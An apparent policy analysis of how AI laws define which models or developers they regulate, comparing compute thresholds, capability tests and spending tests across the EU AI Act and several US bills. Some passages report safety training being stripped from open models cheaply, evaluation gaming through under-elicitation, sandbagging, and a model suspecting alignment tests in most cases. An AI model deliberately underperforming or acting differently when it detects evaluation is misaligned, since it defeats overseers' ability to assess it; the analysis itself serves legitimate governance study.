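Defenders of thresholds accept most of these criticisms. Pistillo and Villalobos call thresholds a simple but imprecise way to find models that deserve attention. Ansari thinks thresholds fail as a complete system but would keep them as a pre-screen. Even Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn want a clear rule, numerical or similar, because they think a multi-part qualitative test would leave companies too uncertain.

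This defence is sound, but it supports some laws better than others. A first filter can catch too many models if a regulator then reviews them and releases the harmless ones, but it shouldn't miss many, because the regulator won't review those. The threshold should therefore be fairly low, and the law should provide a way to exempt harmless models above it and to add dangerous ones below it. The EU has all three. Its threshold is a tenth of the American one, providers can contest the result, and the Commission can designate a model with less compute. The state laws have a higher threshold and no second stage, so the threshold alone determines which models they cover.

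The repairs that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would make a threshold more accurate but also more dependent on undisclosed facts. To apply them, a regulator would need to know whether a model was trained with a teacher model, how large the teacher was, whether the developer expanded an older model, and how much compute the model uses to answer each request. The EU's approach also needs undisclosed information, but regulators can start with a single compute figure and ask for the rest only when a model's classification looks doubtful.

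## Defining the class by what a model can do

A capability criterion classifies a model by what it can do, regardless of how its developer built it. The Center for Data Innovation complains that compute thresholds can put two equally capable models under different rules. A capability criterion puts them in the same class. For example, a distilled model that performs as well as its teacher falls in the teacher's class, and a developer that trains inefficiently takes on no extra duties for using more compute.

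A capability criterion also depends less on secret information. Anyone who can use a released model can set it tasks and count how many it completes, without knowing its size, data or training compute. Test results are also better evidence of danger than training compute, which only predicts what a model can do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) ranks training compute as the cheapest and least accurate indicator of capability. It ranks scores on general tests higher, and tests for specific dangerous abilities highest, in both accuracy and cost.

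### What to compare the model with

Under the EU's AI Act, a model in the systemic-risk class has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines by reference to the most advanced models. The act's explanatory text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111*, describes them as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This standard rises whenever somebody releases a better model, so legislators don't have to amend it. But it doesn't specify how many models count as the most advanced, or how close to them another model has to come.

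*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a more definite version, counting a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A year may be too long. When the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the leading models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). In November one model scored 100%. On that test, a one-year window would have put models scoring under 1% in the same class as the one that scored 100%.

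A law can instead cover models that reach a certain score on general benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The May 2024 version of California's SB 1047 came close to this. As an alternative to its compute threshold, it compared a model's expected performance with that of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations "in 2024". According to *Legal Considerations*, the comparison was to use benchmarks commonly used to measure general performance, but the bill didn't name any.

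Fixing the standard at 2024 would have had the opposite effect to the EU's moving comparison, because more and more ordinary models would have met it as they improved. A developer would also have had to compare its model with one that nobody had released in 2024, since the Center for Data Innovation dates the first model above 10²⁶ to February 2025.

The remaining option is to name a dangerous ability. Executive Order 14110 had a definition of this kind alongside its compute threshold. It covered models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health, and gave three examples:

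- making it substantially easier for non-experts to produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically;
- evading human control through deception or obfuscation.

The largest developers use this approach in their own safety policies. Toh and Jain list Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, all of which set capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and controls on release. Anthropic classified Claude Opus 5.5 in this way when it judged that the model has abilities relevant to known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones.

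A test for dangerous abilities suits a law aimed at a specific harm, and it can cover a specialised model that does badly on everything else. However, it only covers dangers that somebody has thought of. A general score or a comparison with the leading models is a less precise guide to any one danger but is more likely to include a model with unforeseen risks. Toh and Jain would combine several measures and assign a system to the highest tier that any of them indicates, which reduces the risk of missing a dangerous system but increases the risk of restricting a harmless one. Besides capability, they would consider how independently the system acts, on a scale from answering single prompts to acquiring resources or changing its own deployment.

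### How the EU's capability test works

Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, which reproduces the law as of July 2026, a general-purpose AI model can enter the systemic-risk class in two ways:

1. It has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks".
2. The Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

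The 10²⁵ threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets the first condition. Article 51 does not name a test or a score, though it lets the Commission supplement the benchmarks. A provider with a model below the threshold must therefore judge for itself whether the model is as capable as the most advanced ones. For most models, compute is the only clear criterion in the definition. Capability evidence matters mainly when a provider wants to take a model out of the class or the Commission wants to put one in.

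**Rebuttal.** *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) says a provider can contest the classification by showing, from the model's capabilities, that the model doesn't present a systemic risk. The Center for Data Innovation says the provider has to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. These two tests could give different results for a model that matches the most advanced ones but, according to its provider, could do little harm. The second test is closer to Article 51, because the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities.

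If the leading models score about 80% on a set of respected tests, a provider whose model scores 40% has a strong case, and one whose model scores 78% has almost none. A score of 65% is harder to judge, since the act doesn't say how large the gap must be. The case gets easier to make as a model ages, because the provider can compare it with newer and better ones.

Whatever the standard, the presumption gives the provider a reason to disclose, because a model above the threshold stays in the class unless the provider shows that it isn't capable. The burden of proof falls on the provider, which has the model and the test results, rather than on outsiders.

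**Designation.** The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the act, of which *Legal Considerations* counts seven. The first three, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and the training compute. Without a direct compute figure, the Commission can use the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of the training. The fourth is the type of input and output, such as text or images. The others include results on benchmarks and other capability evaluations, and the number of users.

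Developers of closed models usually keep the first three of these facts secret. The Commission can see a model's input and output types for itself, and it can test a released model. It can therefore designate a model without a reliable compute estimate. However, the annex does not weight the criteria or set minimum values for them, so a provider would struggle to predict the decision.

Because of the words "or impact", a mediocre model with an enormous number of users could also qualify, even though no capability test would identify it. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, explains that models below the state of the art can pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or their scaffolding, which is the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks.

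The EU selects models for the class mostly by their overall capability, but its code of practice then directs their providers to specific dangers. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the code narrows systemic risk to four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

### What a usable clause has to fix

*Legal Considerations* distinguishes two ways of drafting a capability criterion. A drafter can set specific, objective criteria, or can describe the ability in general terms and leave its evaluation to whoever interprets the law later. The paper suggests that specific criteria may suit a regulation better, especially if they need frequent updating, while general descriptions are more typical of statutes. Somebody still has to supply the details before a developer can apply the rule. An invented clause shows how many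 there are:

> A model is in the class if, with its safeguards switched off, full internet access and up to ten attempts at each task, it completes at least half of the tasks in the regulator's current hacking test. An approved tester runs the test before release and after every major change to the model.

Changing almost any of these conditions can change which models are in the class.

**Setup.** ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, verified the score of 100%, which belongs to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the organisation as saying that this run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup the same model scored 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Suppose a law covered every model that scored at least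 75%:

| Model and setup | Score | In the class? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, standard setup | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, adapted setup | 100% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2, standard setup | 79% | Yes |

Anthropic's model would be in the class whether the law specified the standard setup or counted the best verified result, but OpenAI's would be in only under the second rule. If a clause said only "scores at least 75% on ARC-AGI-3", OpenAI could argue that its model was excluded, and the regulator could argue that it was included.

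The right setup depends on the law's purpose. If a law ranks models against one another, as the EU's does, they all need to be tested under the same conditions. Otherwise the results will partly reflect how much work went into each setup. Tests for a law aimed at misuse should use the strongest realistic setup, because a criminal or a hostile government will adapt the software to the model.

Whether a model falls in the class can depend on how many attempts it gets at each task. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of completing each hacking task, independently on each attempt. With one attempt per task it completes about 20% of them, with four it completes 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%, and with ten it completes about 89%. The invented clause requires half the tasks, so the model would be in the class with four attempts but not with one. Allowing several attempts is realistic for hacking, since an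 attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked and try again.

**Score and number of runs.** Chance can decide whether a model that scores near the pass mark falls in the class. If a test has 100 tasks and a pass mark of 75, a model that completes 80% of such tasks in the long run would score below 75 in about 9% of runs. If the developer could run five such tests with fresh tasks and report only the lowest score, the model's chance of staying out of the class would rise to about 37%. The clause should therefore fix the number of runs and require the developer to report all of them.

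**Safeguards.** A chatbot that refuses to help with a weapon may still have the knowledge to help. The executive order's definition explicitly applied even if the developer had added technical safeguards against the dangerous use. This matters most for open-weight models. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with less than $200 of compute. Other researchers removed protections from a closed model through the developer's fine-tuning service.

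Classifications based on tests without safeguards are harder for outsiders to verify. A customer can rerun a mathematics benchmark, but may get mostly refusals on a test of weapons knowledge. To test the abilities that worry legislators most, an outsider needs the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

Toh and Jain describe three options for who classifies a model. Developers can classify their own models, which is fast, but nobody checks the result. Regulators can set thresholds in law, which have authority but are coarse and slow to change. The third option, which Toh and Jain prefer, is for an independent body to certify each classification against published evaluations.

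### Results that come too late

A developer can test a finished model only after paying to train it, when a duty that concerns training can no longer have much effect. Even a test just before release can be too early to find all of the model's capabilities. Recital 111 of the EU AI Act acknowledges that people may understand these better after the model reaches the market.

Forecasting solves part of this problem. SB 1047's dropped clause depended on the performance a developer could "reasonably" expect, which the developer could judge before training. But compute predicts average performance across many tests much better than performance on one task. A developer could therefore plausibly predict that its next model will match today's leading models, but would have much less basis for predicting that it will be able to find a certain kind of software flaw.

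A developer can also test checkpoints, the copies of a model's parameters saved during training. A rule might require a test at 10²⁵ FLOP and again each time the total doubles, which means four tests before 10²⁶ (at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵). That would be a small burden for a developer training at that scale. Passing a checkpoint test is good evidence that the model belongs in the class, but failing one is weak evidence that it doesn't, because a checkpoint hasn't yet had post-training and may fail tasks that the finished model can do.

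A sensible rule could use a compute forecast to trigger early duties, such as notifying the regulator and securing the model's weights, and a test of the finished model to determine whether heavier duties apply.

### Results that are misleading

Benchmarks saturate, meaning the best models reach the top of the scale and the test can no longer distinguish them. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from nearly zero to 100% in about eight months. Saturation is a serious problem for a definition that compares models, because a model that improves further can't score above 100%. It matters less for a test of a specific danger. If the ability to complete half the tasks is dangerous enough to justify regulation, a model that completes all of them is in the class, and so is any stronger model.

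Developers can also train on the test material. Toh and Jain name this contamination as a known weakness of benchmarks, and outsiders can hardly check for it while developers keep their training data secret. Contamination makes a model look better than it is, which helps with marketing but would push the model into a regulated class. A developer that wants to stay out of the class can instead prompt the model badly, withhold tools or stop after one attempt, and report a low but genuine score. Evaluators call this under-elicitation.

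Companies have an incentive to advertise high scores but declare low ones to regulators, so a regulator can check one against the other. If a company advertises 100% on a test and declares 70%, the regulator can ask for the test setup that produced the higher score. A clause could also require developers to report the best result they know of. Comparing scores doesn't work for dangerous abilities that no company advertises, such as helping to make a weapon.

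A newer difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which examines how a model tends to behave, for instance whether it breaks rules when it has the chance.

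That finding doesn't show that the model's capability scores are wrong, because a model that suspects a test scores too low only if it deliberately underperforms, which evaluators call sandbagging. Test recognition is a bigger problem for definitions that depend on behaviour. If a law covers models that deceive people or evade control, good behaviour during a recognised test is poor evidence that a model falls outside the law. Drafters can reduce the problem by defining the class by the tasks a model can complete, and leaving its tendencies to the safety assessments that follow classification.

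Independent testing is the usual remedy proposed for doubts about developers' results. Brundage and colleagues argue that published information rarely shows the exact conditions of an evaluation, or whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. They want auditors to choose their own measures, protect their criteria from gaming and have secure access to model internals, training processes and records of how the company used its compute. They also want findings to expire automatically once their assumptions no longer hold. For classification, that would mean retesting a model when its developer changes it or gives it better tools.

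They describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They recommend the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI in general, and want the leading companies to reach the second soon. The top two are not yet feasible. Today an independent tester can catch careless or selective testing, but cannot guarantee that a determined developer has shown it everything.

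### A proposal for a federal definition

The Center for Data Innovation wants the United States to define regulated models by capability instead of compute. It argued in August 2026 that existing definitions lack a strong technical basis and may diverge further as governments revise them. It proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, to write a "dynamic definition" in consultation with the private sector. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to the harms these laws address, such as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage, and would include a process for regular updates.

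The proposal sensibly leaves the definition to technical staff, who can specify tasks, tools and scores in more detail than Congress can. A single federal definition could also spare developers from testing the same model in different ways for different states. But the proposal only describes how to produce a definition and leaves almost all the difficult choices open. It doesn't name the capabilities, the level of performance or the party that runs the tests.

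It also doesn't explain how the government would find the models to test. Testing every model would be wasteful, and testing only those that developers volunteer would miss the ones that matter. The agency would need an inexpensive first filter, and training compute is the obvious candidate. The proposal would probably end up closer to the EU's system than its criticism of compute suggests, with the agency using compute to choose which models to test and then classifying them by capability.

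### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Vague capability wording matters much more when a law bans a model than when it requires a report. The clearest example of a proposed law whose most severe rule depends on capability is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considers it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

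According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill also has a compute threshold, and would pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. The permanent ban depends only on what a system can do. It covers systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

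The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, had announced a wider definition earlier that month. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Requiring a system to exceed people in *most* domains is a narrower test, but it still leaves open whether to compare the system with average adults or with specialists, and how to count domains.

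The dispute is mainly about a further category, systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill defines this as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. The bill would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays even one. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions.

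Reason, a libertarian magazine, argues that this would outlaw the leading developers' current models. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release, which stated that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, which are two of the listed traits. The penalties add to the concern because they apply to reckless as well as intentional violations and could include up to 20 years in prison.

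A court might read "automate" more narrowly, as automating the whole research process and not just parts of it, because the bill seems meant to leave some advanced systems legal. Casar told reporters that it would not pause all AI systems and spoke of medical breakthroughs. The bill would also have companies apply for a charter and submit advanced systems for approval before release, and the new department would have few to approve if every leading model already had a forbidden trait. Under the sponsors' earlier summary, the agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that the sponsors expected developers to repair some systems and keep them.

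Reason still has the better argument about the wording it quotes. Apart from the word "greatly", the text sets no minimum level for the listed traits, and models less capable than the leading ones can deceive people or help with AI research to some degree. If the sponsors intend to exclude existing models, the text needs to specify a threshold for each ability.

Adding a number to "greatly accelerate" would help, but the acceleration would be hard to measure. Reason cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models progressed on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. If AI caused more than half of an increase from 1 to 2, it alone raised the rate above 1.5. Anthropic would then exceed a threshold of 1.5 times the normal pace, but the estimate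 doesn't show whether it would exceed a threshold of 2. The estimate also describes the combined effect of AI use at one company, whereas the ban applies to individual systems, so a prosecutor would still have to show which model was responsible.

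## Defining the class by the developer's revenue or spending

A law can also attach its duties to the company, so that nobody has to work out what each of its models did. A developer-based criterion uses a measure such as annual revenue or research spending, either alone or combined with a test of the company's models. Drafters like these measures because companies already track them and outside auditors already check some of the figures.

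### Revenue, training costs and research budgets

**Annual revenue.** California's SB 53 uses training compute to determine which developers it covers and revenue to determine which of them have additional duties. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It is a *large* frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework, and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

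A developer's affiliates are the companies that control it, the companies it controls, and the companies that share its controlling owner. If a group with $5 billion in sales puts its AI work in a subsidiary that sells nothing, the subsidiary still counts as large. An investor with a minority stake and no control isn't an affiliate, so a start-up doesn't become large merely because a large company buys such a stake in it.

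**The cost of one training run.** The vetoed SB 1047 added a $100 million cost test to its compute threshold. The bill priced the compute at average cloud rates at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer", which gave developers some discretion over the rate. On the same chip assumptions as before, a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would cost more than $100 million at a market rate of $2 an hour. If the developer assessed the rate at $1.40 instead, the cost would be $97 million and the model would not be covered.

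**Yearly research spending.** Michigan's HB 4668 would cover a developer that spends $100 million a year and at least $5 million on one model. This definition needs no compute threshold. A model that costs $5 million is small enough that the class could include a developer whose models are all well below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), sets a much higher threshold. Its sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The clause is illustrative, and the paper suggests that a legislature could instead count only spending on compute.

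### What the accounts show

| Criterion | In audited accounts? | What depends on the developer's word |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | Yes | Which companies are affiliates |
| Yearly spending on all research | Usually | Little, apart from the treatment of chip purchases |
| Yearly spending on AI research | Only in part | Which projects and staff count as AI |
| Cost of one training run | No | Chip-hours, price, and what belongs to the run |

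Revenue is the easiest of these to check. Listed companies publish audited accounts, and large private companies usually have audited accounts for their lenders and investors that a regulator could ask to see. A developer also knows its annual revenue soon after the year ends, which suits California's preference for tests that a developer can apply early.

AI research spending is harder to determine than revenue. American accounting rules require a company to disclose its total research and development expense, but that total covers everything the company researches. For a company that only makes AI models, the total is close to its AI research spending. If a company also develops phones or cars, only the company itself can separate out the AI portion.

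The word "spent" needs a definition too. Suppose a developer buys $4 billion of chips for research and writes them off over five years. Its accounts would show an expense of $800 million a year, which is below a $1 billion threshold, even though it paid four times that threshold in the first year. None of the usual arguments for spending tests covers this problem, but a sentence in the statute saying which figure counts would settle it.

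A developer's accounts don't show the cost of a single training run. That cost is the compute used multiplied by a price, so a regulator who doubts the compute figure has to doubt the cost as well. SB 1047's cost test was therefore as hard to verify as its compute threshold, even though it was stated in dollars.

The compute costs in Anthropic's stock-market filing are good evidence that the company is far above a $1 billion threshold for research spending, but they aren't good evidence of how much any one model cost to train.

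### The case for regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI companies change more slowly than the technology. They count five to ten such firms in the United States. A legislator without technical training can follow who those firms are and roughly what they spend, but can't easily follow how they train their models.

Regulators who define the class by model also face awkward questions about automated research. Suppose a model in the regulated class discovers a better architecture, and the developer uses it to train a new model with less compute than the threshold. Regulators would have to decide whether the new model belongs in the class because a covered model made it possible, and whether the answer changes if human researchers contributed half the ideas or if the new model goes on to discover a third architecture. They can avoid these questions by defining the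 class by the company's spending.

A rule that regulates developers rather than individual models does not need to define a "new" model. A developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous capabilities it has found in anything it is training, storing or selling. Between reports, it would disclose any major decision likely to add risk, whether it called the result a release, an update or a new system.

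The paper makes a good argument that if a law applies only once a model shows a dangerous property, developers have a reason not to look for it. A spending test avoids this problem because it applies regardless of what a company knows about its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also point to dangers that do not come from any single model. A thief might steal the design of a powerful training method, or an employee might sabotage the company's security. A developer might own a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model that has such knowledge, and using the two together would be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, which American law largely regulates as institutions because a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, a manufacturer's actions rarely make a drug more dangerous after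 it leaves the factory.

These examples support duties that cover the whole company, but they don't show that money should decide which companies have them. A law could use a compute threshold to pick the developers and then regulate everything they do. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this as a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 already works partly this way, since training one large model makes a developer subject to duties about internal use and safety procedures. The choice between compute and money therefore depends mostly on which is more stable and easier to check.

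The paper is too optimistic about stability when it expects company spending to change far more slowly than models do. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic's rate of spending on compute and infrastructure was about 90 times as high in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2023. Much of the increase paid for serving customers, but research budgets have grown quickly too. A $1 billion threshold set in 2025 to identify the leading companies may soon include many that are well behind them, and the legislature would have to raise it.

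A developer could evade a spending test by dividing its research among several companies, each below the threshold. Courts and regulators can already counter similar schemes by disregarding the separation between a company and its owner, merging the estates of related companies in a bankruptcy, or treating firms under common control as one bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan think such methods would work even better here, because there are so few frontier developers that a sham division would be easy to spot. SB 53 includes the same idea in its affiliate clause.

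A proposal published by Lawfare also calls for company-wide rules. It would create a self-regulatory organisation, a body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry. The organisation's rules would legally bind all frontier AI developers, who could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court.

### The objection, and three test cases

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out a few weeks earlier and advised against "generic developer-level thresholds". Besides DeepSeek and large companies from other industries, Bommasani and colleagues cite Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which may themselves look small by ordinary measures such as headcount. Their warning concerns customary measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, so it applies fully to revenue or headcount used alone. It applies much less to a test of AI research spending, which means the two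 documents disagree less than they first appear to.

Three invented companies show where each argument holds:

- A retailer has revenue of $80 billion. It spends $40 million a year on AI research, and its best model is mediocre and took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about $7 million of compute.
- A small laboratory has revenue of $20 million. It spends $150 million a year on research, $120 million of it on compute, and its best model matches the leaders after a run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
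- A private company abroad publishes no accounts. It has released the weights of a strong model, and outsiders estimate its training compute at 10²⁵ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten.

| Rule | Retailer | Laboratory | Foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue above $500 million, alone | In | Out | Unknown |
| SB 53, large frontier developer | Out | Out | Probably out |
| SB 1047 | Out | Out | Probably out |
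| Michigan HB 4668 | Out | In | Unknown |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause | Out | Out | Unknown |

The retailer belongs outside the class, and only the plain revenue test includes it. SB 53 excludes it because the law applies a compute test first, and the spending tests exclude it because they don't count grocery revenue. If the retailer raised its AI budget to $1.5 billion and still had a poor model, the sample clause would cover it. That seems acceptable, because a company with such a budget can afford the paperwork, and the duties would already be in place if its next model were much better.

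The California objection is strongest for **the laboratory**. Its model is as capable as anyone's, but four of the five rules don't cover it. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that if dangerous capabilities spread widely, rules for the biggest companies will not be enough, and that they have no "very good answer" for the rest. They maintain that the leading developers would still need rules of their own. That is true, but it leaves the laboratory unregulated.

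How much this matters depends on the law's purpose. If the law is meant to keep models from helping people make weapons, it needs to cover strong models even when their developers have little money. A law about board oversight and internal security loses less by leaving out a firm of 100 people, and sparing small firms may be part of its purpose. Michigan's lower threshold does cover the laboratory, but it also covers many more companies.

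Financial tests fail for a foreign developer because outsiders can't estimate its revenue or research budget, even though they can count the parameters of its open model and roughly estimate the training compute. The two Californian rules give a probable answer only because their compute condition decides the case before revenue or spending has to be considered. An affiliate clause makes the problem worse, since it also requires the accounts of any company with the same owner. DeepSeek, for instance, grew out of a Chinese hedge fund, whose revenue would count if one person controlled both.

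Financial criteria are easiest to apply to American companies that are publicly listed or about to be, and hardest to apply to the foreign developers that regulators know least about.

### California's SB 27

The most ambitious use of a spending test so far is the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, which California State Senator Josh Becker introduced on 7 December 2026. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors it with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The legislature has yet to consider it.

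The bill's heaviest duties fall on a "very large frontier developer". As Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, describe it, this is a developer that meets two conditions:

1. It spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development over the past 12 months, counting compute and staff pay.
2. It has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

The second figure is a tenth of SB 53's threshold, and a companion bill, AB 1, would also use it. Becker said SB 27 would apply to the five fastest-moving laboratories, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), but he did not name them.

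These developers would face two limits on using AI to build better AI. The first is a cap on the share of their compute they could devote to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. The second is a waiting period after a developer last changed a frontier model's weights, during which it could not use the model for frontier research inside the company. It could still train the model further, test it, sell access to it or use it for safety and security. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank. From July 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services could impose further limits or require a minimum share of compute for safety.

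#### The monthly reports

The bill would also require each of these developers to publish a monthly "frontier visibility report". The report would cover the capabilities of the developer's models, its allocation of compute, and surveys of its employees on topics such as how much AI speeds up their work. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, which summarises the senator's press release, lists three categories of compute use: reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers.

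A monthly breakdown of compute use would be far more than developers publish now. A company's accounts show at best what it paid for compute over a quarter or a year, while the breakdown would also show what the compute was for. It still wouldn't reveal the training compute of a particular model, because the bill covers how a company's total compute is divided among uses, not among models. Only companies already in the class would have to report, so the reports can't help a regulator find a developer that wrongly believes it is outside the class.

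The timetable looks doubtful. The cap and the waiting period would start on 1 April 2027, but Californian bills usually take effect the following January (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). An earlier start needs a two-thirds vote or another special route, such as the budget. Congress might also intervene. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws on model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026).

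#### The AI Futures Project's critique

Lifland and colleagues write for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. They support SB 27 and advised one of its sponsors, but they also criticize the bill, and several of their criticisms concern the definition.

**Work can move to smaller models.** The waiting period applies only to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the cap may also end up exempting smaller models. A developer could distill a model with 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP and use thousands of copies for research the next day. Lifland and colleagues think training methods are improving so quickly that a new model below the threshold can probably outperform an older, larger one that has waited several months. They recommend removing or revising the exemption.

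The 10²⁵ FLOP line also affects who is in the class, because only research on models above it counts toward the $1 billion. Suppose a company spends $900 million on research on models above the line and $700 million on research on smaller ones. Its research budget is $1.6 billion, but only $900 million counts under the bill, so the company is outside the class. Developers also try many ideas on small models before using them in a large one. If they could record those experiments as research on small models, some could leave the class without changing what they do.

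This second loophole matters most for companies fairly near the line. A company with a research budget of $10 billion would have to book more than 90% of it to small models, which would be hard to defend. By contrast, any company can use the exemption for small models.

As drafted, the bill's financial criterion depends on the compute of every model the company works on. Counting all spending on general-purpose AI research, whatever the size of the model, would close the loophole this creates and bring the test closer to one an auditor could apply using the company's accounts.

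**Each developer chooses how to measure.** The bill counts operations but lets developers pick the method. Suppose a company uses 100,000 chips for research and 100,000 identical ones to serve customers. The research chips work in a 16-bit format at 40% utilisation, and the others in an 8-bit format, at twice the peak speed, but with 10% utilisation. Three plausible methods give three answers:

| Method | Research share of compute |
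|---|---|
| Peak speed, treating all chips as 16-bit | 50% |
| Peak speed in the format each chip uses | 33% |
| Operations the chips really performed | 67% |

Under a 40% cap, the company would comply if its share were calculated by the second method but break the law under the other two. Lifland and colleagues add that a developer can lower its reported share by how it assigns its chips, and that one with a wider mix of chips has more room to do so. This makes the cap easy to exploit and unfair to developers with a narrower mix.

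Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses the bill but reports that Roon, a pseudonymous commentator who likes AB 1, worries about caps set as a fraction of compute. One difficulty is that a developer can raise its research allowance by serving more customers. With a 40% cap and a million chips, it could use 400,000 for research. Adding 500,000 chips for customers would raise that to 600,000.

**Outsiders can do the research.** A start-up could use a very large developer's newest model for AI research without any waiting period, and its work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. The results might then reach the developer. Tests of common control wouldn't prevent this, because the two companies can be independent.

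White, in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*, notes that independent evaluators would check the monthly reports. But Lifland and colleagues point out that this requirement starts only on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and that the regulator cannot itself audit developers in the meantime. The attorney general could seek fines of up to $1 million per violation per day or an unspecified percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater. To prove a violation before October 2028, though, the state would have to rely largely on figures the developer calculated by its own method.

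## Deciding what developers must disclose, and to whom

Every criterion for a regulated class depends on at least one fact that only the developer knows for certain, such as a compute total, a test result or a research budget. A law that uses the criterion must therefore require the developer to disclose that fact to someone. Nobody can enforce the definition if the law requires too little disclosure, but requiring too much gives developers good grounds to resist and leaves the government guarding secrets it doesn't need.

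### The least information each criterion needs

The table gives the minimum that an authority needs to classify a model or company, and how much of it other people should have.

| Criterion | The authority | Companies that build on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Total in FLOP, counting method, uncertainty | A minimum figure | Whether the model is above the threshold |
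| Capability | All test results and their conditions | Results and conditions for ordinary tasks | The same, and whether the model is in the class |
| Modification of another model | Name of the base model, compute added | The same | Name of the base model |
| Spending | Audited figures and what they include | Nothing | Whether the company is in the class |

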